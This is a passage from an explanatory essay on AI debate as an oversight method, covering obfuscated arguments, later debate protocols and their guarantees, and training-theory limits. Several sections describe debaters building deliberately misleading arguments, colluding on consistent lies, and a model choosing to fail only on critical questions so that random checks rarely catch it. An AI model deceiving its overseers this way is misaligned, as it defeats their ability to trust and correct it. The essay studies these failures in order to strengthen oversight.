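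If Bob could always pick the right interval, he would reach the factor in about 308 rounds, so picking correctly is as hard as factoring RSA-2048. If he guesses, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. If he misses it, the last number does not divide RSA-2048, and the judge awards the debate to Alice.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano used the term "obfuscated argument" for a false argument split into so many steps that neither debater can find the faulty one with a reasonable amount of computation.

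Bob can't settle the debate by showing the judge the result of the primality test, because he would have to prove that the test is reliable. Alice could then copy his objection and say that his proof must contain a mistake somewhere, although she can't tell where. If the judge requires an objector to name the faulty step, Bob can't refute Alice's false argument, but if the judge accepts "there is a mistake somewhere", the same objection could defeat any long honest argument. Checking individual steps would take a very large number of checks to tell the two arguments apart, because all the steps of the honest argument are correct and so are almost all the steps of the obfuscated one.

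Barnes and Christiano doubted that factoring itself would cause trouble in practice. Bob could probably persuade a judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than searching 10³⁰⁸ numbers, and that Alice should be able to find any mistake in the proof. They worried more about arguments where no such difference is visible.

### Obfuscated arguments in physics debates

Barnes and Christiano had encountered obfuscated arguments in debates between people. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. The judges were online workers who had answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Over time, the researchers changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words, but they had no fix for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could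 tell, a debater could construct one for every physics problem they had studied.

They also give a general recipe, which is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, her first assertion is false, and if A is true, her second one is. So exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which without settling whether A is true. She can split both assertions again in a similar way, using new statements that nobody can settle either. After ten rounds she is defending 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false. In a physics debate, she would choose sub-claims that sound relevant and are about 50 per cent likely to be true even if her answer is wrong.

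The honest arguments in these debates didn't look very different from the dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments and reached around 30 steps in each before they had expanded half of it. At the end points, the debaters often disagreed only slightly, and the largest gap in their confidence was between near certainty and 96 per cent. A judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

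This is good evidence that skilled people can build obfuscated arguments in ordinary language. It is weaker evidence that other experts would miss the flaws, because the researchers hadn't systematically tested that. The tactic also gave dishonest debaters less of an added advantage in free-form debates, where they had many other ways to create confusion.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that "if the debaters are in P then we can only trust conclusions in MA". MA is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that a randomised algorithm can check in polynomial time. It contains NP, which is defined the same way but with a deterministic checker. In terms of complexity classes, limiting the debaters therefore removes most of the gain from NP to PSPACE.

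### Writing out the whole computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out every step. Everyone starts with the same instructions, which may call for human judgement at some steps. The simplest version of the debate has three stages.

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation. Where the instructions call for human judgement, she predicts the answer a person would give.
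2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, consulting human judgement at most once. If the step is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

An honest Bob can carry out the instructions himself and point to the first step where Alice's version differs from his. Alice can't choose her own way of dividing up the question, because the instructions are fixed. If they describe a primality test for RSA-2048, she has to write out a run of that test instead of making her argument about ten intervals.

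If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater does O(T log T) work, whichever side is honest. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so debating multiplies the work of finding the answer by only about 20, up to a constant factor. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement O(1) times, a number that doesn't grow with T. If a computation calls for a million human judgements at a minute each, checking it directly would take almost two years without a break, whereas the judge in this debate needs one minute of human judgement.

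The protocol allows cross-examination, in which the judge questions separate copies of the debaters that can't coordinate their answers. This lets the judge check a single step of the transcript without reading the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination, which is essentially the snapshot debate from the proof of Theorem 1. The honest debater's work is again O(T log T), so the snapshot debate still works for limited debaters as long as they can run the whole program.

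Another version covers problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. In the review of caffeine research, for example, the researcher might let the AI system choose the method. Alice writes out a plan and a justification for it, and then the debate proceeds as before. The bound on the honest side's work doesn't include the work of finding the plan.

The protocol excludes any problem for which the honest debater can neither run the full computation nor write out a full argument. That includes the 2¹⁰⁰-step example from Theorem 1, unless somebody knows a shorter method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a very capable AI system might also reach answers by computations that have no polynomial-length transcript that humans could check. Even a polynomial-length transcript can be hard to produce. For example, an AI system that submitted a change to a large program would have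 to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

The simplest version of debate with limited debaters gains nothing in terms of complexity classes, because a judge with polynomial time and unrestricted access to human judgement could carry out the same instructions as the debaters alone. Debate still helps by letting the judge consult human judgement once, where direct checking might need a million consultations. This saving isn't visible in a complexity class that treats all polynomials alike.

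### Why debaters want to skip steps

Because of the polynomial slow-down, writing out every human-readable step may take far too much computation. In the earlier example, 10⁶ AI steps became 10¹² human-readable ones. If Alice writes out only her own 10⁶ steps and then expands the one Bob disputes into 10⁶ human-readable steps, she writes 2 × 10⁶ steps in total.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this shortcut fails. Alice can fill her short transcript with answers to questions that neither debater can settle, such as whether a given interval contains a factor. Bob then doesn't know which step to dispute, so he has to expand all of them to be sure of finding the false one.

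The same post explores a way for Bob to expose the bluff. He could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice for the factors of the product. If she claims there are none, he can prove her wrong. This requires test questions that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones, and Bob can't always make them. For example, a proof-of-work puzzle asks for an input whose cryptographic hash meets some condition, and preparing such a puzzle with a known solution is itself hard. A reader also objected that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". Irving acknowledged that he didn't know how to make the protocol work.

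### Asking for probabilities

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Bob says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the answer "yes".
2. Alice splits the current claim into a small number of sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how their truth or falsity goes together.
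4. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. That sub-claim becomes the current claim, and they return to stage 2 until they reach a question that human judgement can settle.

In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for the current claim with what his new probabilities imply about it. Alice gains points in proportion to the gap if she predicted its direction and loses points if she predicted it wrongly. The last round compares Bob's earlier probability with human judgement instead. The stakes increase each round, so when a dishonest Bob finally has to tell the truth or contradict the judge, an honest Alice wins back more than she has lost.

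In the example with ten intervals, Bob says that each has a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor and that exactly one interval contains a factor, which is consistent with his certainty that the number isn't prime. Alice can't tell the intervals apart either. If she picks one and bets that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. Her expected gain is zero whichever way she bets, so an obfuscated argument no longer helps her.

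A dishonest Bob can treat an honest argument in the same way. Suppose Alice correctly claims that a 100-step proof is valid, which requires every step to be correct. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. Alice knows that every step is correct, but on any one of them she can only show that Bob is off by one percentage point. Her reward for telling the truth is therefore tiny, and it shrinks further over several rounds.

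The guarantee for honest answers therefore needs a stability assumption. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call a decomposition ρ-stable if, for every ε, the main conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The proof with 100 steps has ρ = 100, because a one per cent chance of error in each step can make it certain that one fails. An argument with many independent pieces of evidence can have a much smaller ρ. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she does badly even when she is right, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing from instability.

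This version corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint, which defined stability through conditional probabilities. The corrected theorem is weaker than the 2018 one in two respects besides stability.

The guarantee against false answers is an average over a distribution of questions. Alice's average reward falls if she answers dishonestly, but the judge may still be unable to tell who is right in a particular debate. The theorem also concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. For any dishonest strategy that Alice commits to, Bob has a strategy that limits her reward and takes only a moderate amount of computation, but that strategy may depend on hers in a complicated way. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that consults the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure, so the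 proof establishes that the strategy exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find it.

The theorem's numerical requirements are also demanding. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, it guarantees that Alice answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly if, on all but about 1 question in 410,000, she has a stable decomposition and knows the answers to all the sub-claims. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and more than 10^89 for 99. These are sufficient conditions and upper bounds, so the protocol may require less in practice. However, in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models on the protocol and did not reach the honest equilibrium.

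In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscation. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. Her problem had always been how to tell an honest but delicate argument from an obfuscated one, because a judge who only needs to avoid being fooled can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. When asked about a case in which Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, he replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with the same knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that it could fail if Alice were a stronger model than Bob.

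### Ninety-nine papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a random check. It covers the same class of stable problems, but its guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

Their example is a claim that is true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1/4, of picking one she lied about.

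Now suppose she says that exactly 50 papers support the claim. If even one of them doesn't, the majority is lost. Bob's random check has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that paper, and he has to check all 50 to be certain.

The quantity ρ, which here goes by the name of fractional block sensitivity, extends this reasoning to other ways of combining sub-claims. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse the main conclusion. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total:

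ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σᵢ∈B tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ, its weight divided by the total weight. If Alice's main claim is false, the sub-claims she has answered wrongly form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The 66 papers each get a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 4, while the 50 papers each get a weight of 1, so ρ = 50.

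The full protocol repeats this for d rounds. Alice splits a claim and states which sub-claims are true. Bob calculates ρ for her split, and Alice loses immediately if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he draws a sub-claim at random, and Alice splits that one. After the last round, a human judges the remaining sub-claim. If the opening claim is false, there is at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance that Alice loses early or that the final sub-claim is false, so the debaters need to repeat the debate about ρᵈ times to expect to catch her once.

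Suppose there are five rounds, and every claim along the way rests on a majority among 99 sub-claims.

| Limit on ρ | Supporting sub-claims Alice needs, out of 99 | Runs for one expected catch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 55 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 312 million |
| None (check everything) | 50 | 9.5 billion |

With a limit of 4, catching a false claim with 95 per cent probability takes about 3,070 runs, each ending in one human judgement. That is a lot of judgements, but it is conceivable for an important question. The number is this low because the protocol rejects true claims that have narrower support. For example, if 65 of 99 papers support Alice's claim, ρ is 65/16, slightly over the limit, and she loses although she is right.

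Honesty can also be the best strategy by only a small margin. In a single debate of five rounds with ρ = 4, an honest Alice always wins, but a lying Alice may win 99.9 per cent of the time. Training has to detect this difference of 0.1 percentage points, which again takes on the order of a thousand debates.

### The matching lower bound

No cleverer protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees Alice's whole tree of sub-claims and can put m questions to human judgement, choosing each based on earlier answers. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any way of choosing the questions, some of the human answers can be changed so that the main claim becomes false and the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of noticing. The changed answers are the ones the checker is least likely to ask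 for.

To be right 90 per cent of the time on both true and false claims, the checker therefore needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. With five rounds, that minimum is 819 for ρ = 4 and 250 million for ρ = 50. For ρ = 4, the random protocol achieves the same reliability with about 2,360 runs, less than three times the minimum.

The bound counts Bob's own predictions of human judgement as well as the judge's consultations, so it is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks one question but Bob may have to go through all 9.5 billion. It assumes that the questions at the ends of the tree are all different, and that human judgement is a black box whose workings nobody can exploit. Li and colleagues conclude that, to get further, theorists would have to relax the black-box assumption or find a way to exploit Alice's computational limits.

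### What this concedes to critics of the 2018 theorem

The 2018 protocol requires Bob to determine which of Alice's sub-claims is false. Li and colleagues accept the main objection, that this is a serious problem for any debater with limited computing power, which includes every real debater.

Their measure also shows that the 2018 construction does badly when Bob has to guess. In the proof of Theorem 1, a claim is true only if both of its halves are, which gives a ρ of only 2. But a computation of 2ˢ steps takes s rounds, so ρᵈ is 2ˢ, the full number of steps. If Bob chose halves at random, he would need about that many debates, which could be 1.3 × 10³⁰ for the program with 100-bit snapshots. The theorem gets its reach from arguments in which one wrong step invalidates the whole argument, and limited debaters handle those arguments worst.

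None of the protocols for limited debaters comes close to PSPACE. They cover arguments that the honest side can write out in full, or that still hold when some of their parts are wrong. Where ρ is smaller than the number of sub-claims, the reduction in work compared with checking everything is usually polynomial, because d usually grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The difference between 1,024 runs and 9.5 billion would matter a great deal to an overseer, but it doesn't change a problem's complexity class.

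Stable arguments may not need a debate at all. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They show that a single AI system can prove its result to a judge if the result doesn't change when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The judge consults human judgement on the order of 1/ε times, or roughly 100 times if one answer in a hundred may be wrong. Li and colleagues reply that this method needs the whole computation laid out in advance, whereas in a debate Alice can decide how to split a claim when she comes to it. This advantage matters for open-ended questions, but it is much smaller than the step from NP to PSPACE.

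The later theory covers less than Theorem 1, but unlike Theorem 1 it applies to a single question of fixed size. Given an argument for an answer, one can calculate the computing power required from the number of rounds and the sensitivity of each split. The theory's usefulness then depends on how many true answers have an argument with a low ρ. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that such arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, based on a majority-vote construction that goes back to von Neumann. They left open how often such evidence can be found in practice, and whether a human judge could tell that it is independent. Mathematical proofs usually don't have a low ρ because every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software such as Lean and using debate for less formal claims.

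## Does the worst case matter for models that learn from training?

"Worst case" has two meanings in the theory of debate. Theorists rank complexity classes such as PSPACE by their hardest inputs, which may be too hard for any system that could be built. They also prove guarantees that an honest debater wins on every input, against any opponent. A critic can deny that the ranking describes trained models and still want the guarantee.

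### Hard inputs and guarantees without exceptions

Programmers can tolerate a bad worst case for speed but not for correctness. Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists, typically sorts a million items with about 25 million comparisons, but a simple version takes about 500 billion on the worst lists. Programmers use it anyway because those lists rarely turn up. They wouldn't accept a version that sorted those lists incorrectly.

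Trained models almost certainly can't play optimally on the hardest inputs to PSPACE problems, which limits how much of Theorem 1 applies to them. But a laptop can count the primes below a million in a fraction of a second, so an honest debater can play the halving game for that range perfectly and beat every opponent. Restricting debate to manageable questions doesn't make it any more acceptable for a guarantee to fail on some of them. Doubly-efficient debate has a guarantee that covers every computation the honest side can write out in full.

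Overseers have reason to want worst-case guarantees because a user may search for a wording that makes a system fail, and the system's own answers may influence what people ask next. A high average score on past questions doesn't ensure good performance in either case.

### The argument from unbuildable debaters

A commenter on Hubinger's 2020 post about complexity classes used the hardness of PSPACE to question the safety arguments for debate and several related methods. The argument has three premises and two conclusions.

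1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. Systems that behaved optimally under these methods would solve problems outside P.
3. So nobody can build systems that behave optimally under these methods.
4. The existing arguments for the safety of these methods are about optimal behaviour.
5. So those arguments don't establish that the systems people can build would be safe.

The opening premise needs qualifying. Another commenter objected that an ordinary computer can solve many problems outside P if the inputs are small or the user is willing to wait, and the original commenter replied that "can" meant "can in practice". Including quantum computers changes little, because few theorists expect them to solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently.

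The second premise assumes that P and PSPACE differ, and it also depends on which questions are debated. For questions about primes below a million, optimal play is easy and the argument doesn't apply. However, people mostly want debate for much harder questions, where they can rarely show that optimal play is feasible.

With these repairs, the argument shows that a proof about optimal debaters is not, by itself, a reason to expect trained debaters to be honest, though it doesn't show that they would be dishonest.

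One commenter replied that P is only an analogy for what the human judge can do. The opening premise then becomes "nobody can build a machine that solves problems the judge can't solve", which is much less plausible. The commenter thinks the proofs show how a method could outperform a person, and finds the debate proof more convincing than Hubinger's proofs for other methods. Hubinger's proofs have the AI system simulate a Turing machine step by step, which nobody expects a real system to do. In the debate proof, the players narrow down a disagreement, and this is also why people expect debate to reward honesty in practice.

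In an ordinary debate about a medical treatment, as in the proof, Bob has to find the part of Alice's case that is wrong. This similarity is a good reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it doesn't show that the proof's result applies to trained models. The analogy doesn't preserve the proof's claim about what machines can compute, and existing arguments still assume optimal play.

The other reply was that trained models won't be optimal, but that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful. The person who made the argument responded that this reply is compatible with both conclusions. Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily apply to real models. He didn't count this against the methods, but thought they need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. Whether debate has such guarantees depends on what happens when debaters play well but not perfectly.

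### Play near the optimum

Irving and colleagues had already accepted in their original proposal that approximately optimal play is what matters in practice. They hoped that near-optimal debaters, though they would sometimes miss an argument, would not deliberately mislead the judge, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument". They thought theorists could probably define approximate play precisely by adding randomness to the model. They also expected these debaters' behaviour to depend heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values hearing a better argument relative to hearing about a flaw.

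In some protocols, a debater who is nearly perfect on each move can still lose most debates. Suppose Alice makes a false claim in the 100-round snapshot debate and then plays perfectly. If Bob has a 99 per cent chance of picking a false half in each round, he gets through all 100 rounds without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9 per cent per round, he succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

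Training also has to reach good play and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater who starts lying again. One remedy is to train against a pool of earlier versions. The first AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself, trained this way, but later versions worked without the pool. Irving and colleagues found such programs encouraging but knew of no theory explaining why self-play should reliably converge to optimal play.

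This question was still unresolved in 2025, when UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its alignment team's research agenda. According to the agenda, learning theory can show that training gets close to the optimum, "but only if everything is convex". Convex roughly means that the measure of error is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill from anywhere leads to the lowest point. Neural networks don't have this property.

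### Where the remaining failures fall

Even if training gets close to the optimum, "close" is usually defined in terms of average reward. A debater is within ε of optimal if no change of strategy would raise its average reward by more than ε. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. A debater who plays perfectly on 999,000 questions out of a million, and lies and loses on the other 1,000, is within 0.001 of optimal, whichever 1,000 questions those are.

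UK AISI raises this problem for asymptotic guarantees, its term for proofs that a system will meet some specification if the training process has enough resources, such as training time and good human data. If theorists can deal with obfuscated arguments, UK AISI expects learning theory to guarantee a success rate of 1−ε for some small ε. Standard theory assumes that the remaining failures are random and follow the distribution of the data, but in the worst case for safety, the model is capable enough to choose when they happen.

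A guarantee of 99.9 per cent success over a million questions allows 1,000 failures. Suppose 100 of the questions are critical, such as whether a piece of code is safe to run on a company's main servers. If the 1,000 failures are random, the expected number among the critical questions is 0.1. If the model can choose which questions to fail, it can fail on all 100 critical ones and answer almost everything else correctly, and its success rate will be 99.99 per cent, better than the guarantee requires. An overseer who checks 1,000 answers at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 100 failures.

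To fail specifically on the critical questions, the model would have to recognise them and have some reason to fail on them. Nothing in the theory of debate implies that it would, but a guarantee about average performance doesn't rule it out. A guarantee for each individual question would rule it out, as long as its assumptions also held on the critical questions. This is the main reason worst-case guarantees matter for trained models, even if the models never encounter a worst-case input in the sense of complexity theory.

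Developers can also try to limit the harm from a few failures. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and that the system may coordinate its errors, then ask how many bad actions it would take to cause a disaster. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a system that takes 5,000 actions before its developers reset it makes about five errors on average, so the argument works only if sabotage would take many more than five. It fails wherever one or two errors could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues hope, and think it plausible, that human judges miss serious errors less often, which would make the remaining errors mostly harmless. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs, so that nobody relies on any single response.

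### Learning what convinces the judge

Theorem 1 and the argument from unbuildable debaters both treat an AI system's advantage over people as computing power. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think the advantage is more likely to be learned knowledge. If the extended Church–Turing thesis is right, even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone the hardest cases of PSPACE-hard problems.

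Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and so seems to solve an NP-hard problem. They infer that it has learned something about the proteins that actually occur. This is plausible, because living things make only a tiny and unusual selection of all possible proteins, and a system can predict those well without being able to predict every possible one.

Lechner and colleagues also object that earlier theory assumes debaters already know how the judge decides. During training, debaters have to learn this from verdicts. In their model, the same steps repeat for T rounds.

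1. The environment poses a yes-or-no question.
2. Alice predicts the answer.
3. Alice and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments.
4. Both see the judge's verdict, which depends on the question and on their arguments.

The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they are facing. For each possible judge and each question, there is exactly one answer that Alice can defend against every reply, and the model defines this as the true answer. The model therefore excludes the possibility that a real judge's verdicts may favour something other than the truth even under optimal play. A mistake is a wrong prediction by Alice. Nobody tells the debaters when she has made one, and they can't reliably infer it from the verdict, because she may have defended a true answer badly or Bob may have attacked a false one badly.

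Lechner and colleagues first consider debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. They define a number d, the debate learning dimension, from a tree of all the ways the rounds could go. They prove that the best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistakes, whatever the questions and whichever judge from the set it faces, and that no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer. The model puts no limit on computing power, so d measures only how hard it is to learn what convinces the judge.

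### Opponents and partners

Debaters who compete may learn less, depending on their goals. In one example, Alice has two possible arguments about a single question. One is decisive, so the judge gives the correct verdict whatever Bob replies, but if she uses the other, Bob's reply determines the verdict. Alice doesn't know the correct answer or which argument is decisive, so she starts at random and changes her approach only when she loses.

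Suppose Bob always replies in a way that supports Alice's answer. If Alice starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument, she wins every round and never corrects herself. The chance of this is one in four, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4. Yet Bob's strategy is optimal if his goal is to minimise his worst-case losses, because in the worst case Alice gives the correct answer with the decisive argument every time, and Bob loses every round whatever he does.

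Lechner and colleagues therefore replace losses with regret, which for Bob means the losses he could have avoided. If Bob minimises regret, he attacks Alice's answer whenever an attack can succeed, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

The paper's next example is meant to show that even debaters who minimise regret can fail where partners succeed. It has one special question and infinitely many numbered ones. The debaters know the answer to every numbered question is "no", but when Bob attacks, Alice can defend that answer only by guessing the result of a hidden coin flip, with a new coin for each question. On the special question, the judge always gives the correct verdict, regardless of the arguments.

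Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they answer "no" to all the numbered questions, guess once on the special one, and remember the verdict. If every question is a new numbered one, a competing Alice can't avoid losing half the rounds on average, so the lowest worst-case regret she can achieve is T/2. An Alice who guesses afresh each time the special question comes up has the same worst-case regret, so her strategy also counts as optimal. But if the environment asks only the special question, she will keep getting it wrong half the time, however many rounds she plays.

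Alice can learn in this example despite competing with Bob, although Lechner and colleagues describe it as a case where learning is impossible for adversarial debaters. If she remembers the first verdict on the special question, she makes at most one mistake, but her worst-case regret is still T/2. Worst-case regret only counts the sequence of questions on which she does worst, so doing well on other sequences doesn't lower it. Ordinary training would give her a reason to remember the verdict, because it rewards her in the rounds that actually take place.

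They conclude that developers should explore training with cooperating debaters. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered a related change, rewarding both debaters when both are honest, and thought it would make debate less safe. Nobody has a definition of honesty that training could apply directly, so the two debaters could collude on mutually consistent lies. The cooperating debaters in the learning model don't do this because they are assumed to want to predict the true answers. Developers can't simply train for that goal when they don't know the true answers.

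### What a misjudged round costs

The learning model also covers judges who sometimes give the wrong verdict. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there is a set of possible judges for which cooperating debaters can keep to d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k rounds are misjudged, however, the debaters can be forced to make on the order of kd mistakes.

The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments, which is 40 arguments when d = 10. Either none of them convinces the judge and the true answer is "no", or exactly one does and the true answer is "yes". The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If Alice alternates between "yes" and "no" during those rounds, she makes ten mistakes.

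Now suppose the judge may wrongly reject the convincing argument up to 100 times. The debaters must try an argument 101 times to rule it out, and ruling out all 40 takes 2,020 rounds. If the judge says "no" every time, both answers remain possible until the last of these rounds. Under one of the two answers, at least half of Alice's predictions up to then are wrong, so the environment can force any deterministic strategy to make 1,010 mistakes with a judge that is wrong in only about 5 per cent of the rounds.

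For debaters who may randomise, the published proof gives an average of about kd mistakes. This figure is too high, because the proof treats the two answers as equally likely for as long as the judge keeps saying "no", even though every argument the debaters rule out makes "no" more probable. Correcting this roughly halves the figure, but the number of mistakes still grows in proportion to kd.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, except in the k rounds where the feedback is wrong. The number of mistakes is then at most

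k + O(√(kL) + L),

where L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes needed when all the feedback is right. With k = 100 and L = 10, this is 100 plus some constant times 42. As the number of rounds grows, the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong feedback. Each piece of wrong feedback therefore costs an ordinary learner about one extra mistake, while a misjudged debate can cost on the order of d.

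In that construction, the judge's errors all fall on the one argument that matters, but less targeted errors can also do damage. In another example, every question has the same unknown answer, and three of the four possible combinations of arguments lead to the correct verdict. If the debaters argue at random and Alice predicts whatever the judge has said most often, she is expected to make fewer than nine mistakes, however long they continue. Now suppose the judge rules for the wrong answer in a randomly chosen third of the rounds. The correct verdict then appears with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts contain no information about the answer, and Alice is wrong half the time. An ordinary learner who saw the right answer in two thirds of the rounds could soon identify it by majority.

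Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that limits the effect of misjudged rounds. The debaters run 4k copies of the learner that is best when the judge makes no errors. Alice predicts whatever most copies recommend, and one copy, chosen at random, supplies the arguments and receives the verdict. Each misjudged round can affect only one copy, so at least 3k of the 4k copies have received only correct verdicts. The expected number of mistakes is at most 16kd for any set of possible judges, so a limited number of misjudged rounds can't prevent the debaters from learning.

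These bounds assume the least favourable judge and sequence of questions, just as complexity theory assumes the hardest inputs, so they may be as pessimistic about training as PSPACE-completeness is about computation. Language models are trained on a great deal of human argument before debate training begins, and can probably predict fairly well what persuades people. This should rule out many possible judges and may make d small. But nobody has estimated d for a human judge, and without an estimate we can't use the theorem to predict how many mistakes a given number of misjudged debates would cause.

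## Can natural-language claims stand in for formal ones?

In both Theorem 1 and the learning model, every question has exactly one correct answer. Questions about research or policy are often less clear-cut, and people debate them in words whose meaning can shift.

### What the proofs require of a claim

In the proof of Theorem 1, Alice claims that one snapshot of a program leads to another in t steps. The proof relies on three properties of this claim.

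- It is either true or false.
- It keeps the same meaning throughout the debate, because Alice writes out every snapshot in full.
- It breaks into parts that settle it. The whole claim is true exactly when both halves are.

The claim that caffeine helps college students learn may have none of these properties.

The claim that caffeine improves learning may be neither true nor false unless somebody specifies the students, the dose and the kind of learning. Caffeine might help tired students and harm anxious ones, or improve memory for a list of words without affecting exam results. An honest debater would then have no correct answer to defend. Even physics puzzles can have this problem. In *Writeup*, their account of OpenAI's debate experiments, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe several puzzles that seemed promising until they tried to construct dishonest arguments about them. They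 then realised that the question was underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer.

The meaning of a word can also change during the debate. Suppose Alice argues that caffeine improves learning, that better learning raises exam marks, and that caffeine therefore raises exam marks. If Bob challenges the first step, she says "learning" means remembering a list of words the next day. If he challenges the second, she says it means mastering a course. Each step may be true in one sense of the word, while no single sense makes both true.

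Finally, a conclusion can be false even when every part of the argument for it is true. Alice might say that there are 40 published trials, that all were well run, and that 30 found a benefit. Her conclusion could still be false if, for instance, researchers ran another hundred trials, found no benefit and never published them. Bob then has no false part to pick, so he has to attack the step from the parts to the conclusion, which is itself a claim in ordinary language. In the physics debates, dishonest arguments often consisted of true statements but divided up the problem in a misleading way. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own.

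### Pinning down a meaning

One physics debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is under water. If it means the ice together with the air bubble, the displacement and the water level stay the same. The honest debater had to explain this within a tight character limit, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably.

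Ambiguous wording can hide an error even in a claim about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, there are two (5 and 7), but she has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, 7 is the only one and her count of two is wrong.

Barnes and colleagues propose cross-examination as a remedy. Bob asks copies of Alice whether 5 counts as "between 5 and 10". The copies don't know which part of her argument he will attack, so they can't tailor their answers to defend it. If they answer consistently, Bob knows which part to challenge. If they contradict one another, he can show the judge the contradiction.

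In the theory, cross-examination also raises the limit of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. It does this by resolving ambiguity. When a snapshot is too long for the transcript, Alice can only describe it, and an enormous number of snapshots may fit her description. Her copies' answers about individual bits commit her to a single snapshot.

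Barnes and colleagues suspected that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination. Cross-examination also establishes only what Alice means. If the person who asked about caffeine had no particular kind of learning in mind, questioning Alice won't supply one.

### Treating human judgement as a black box

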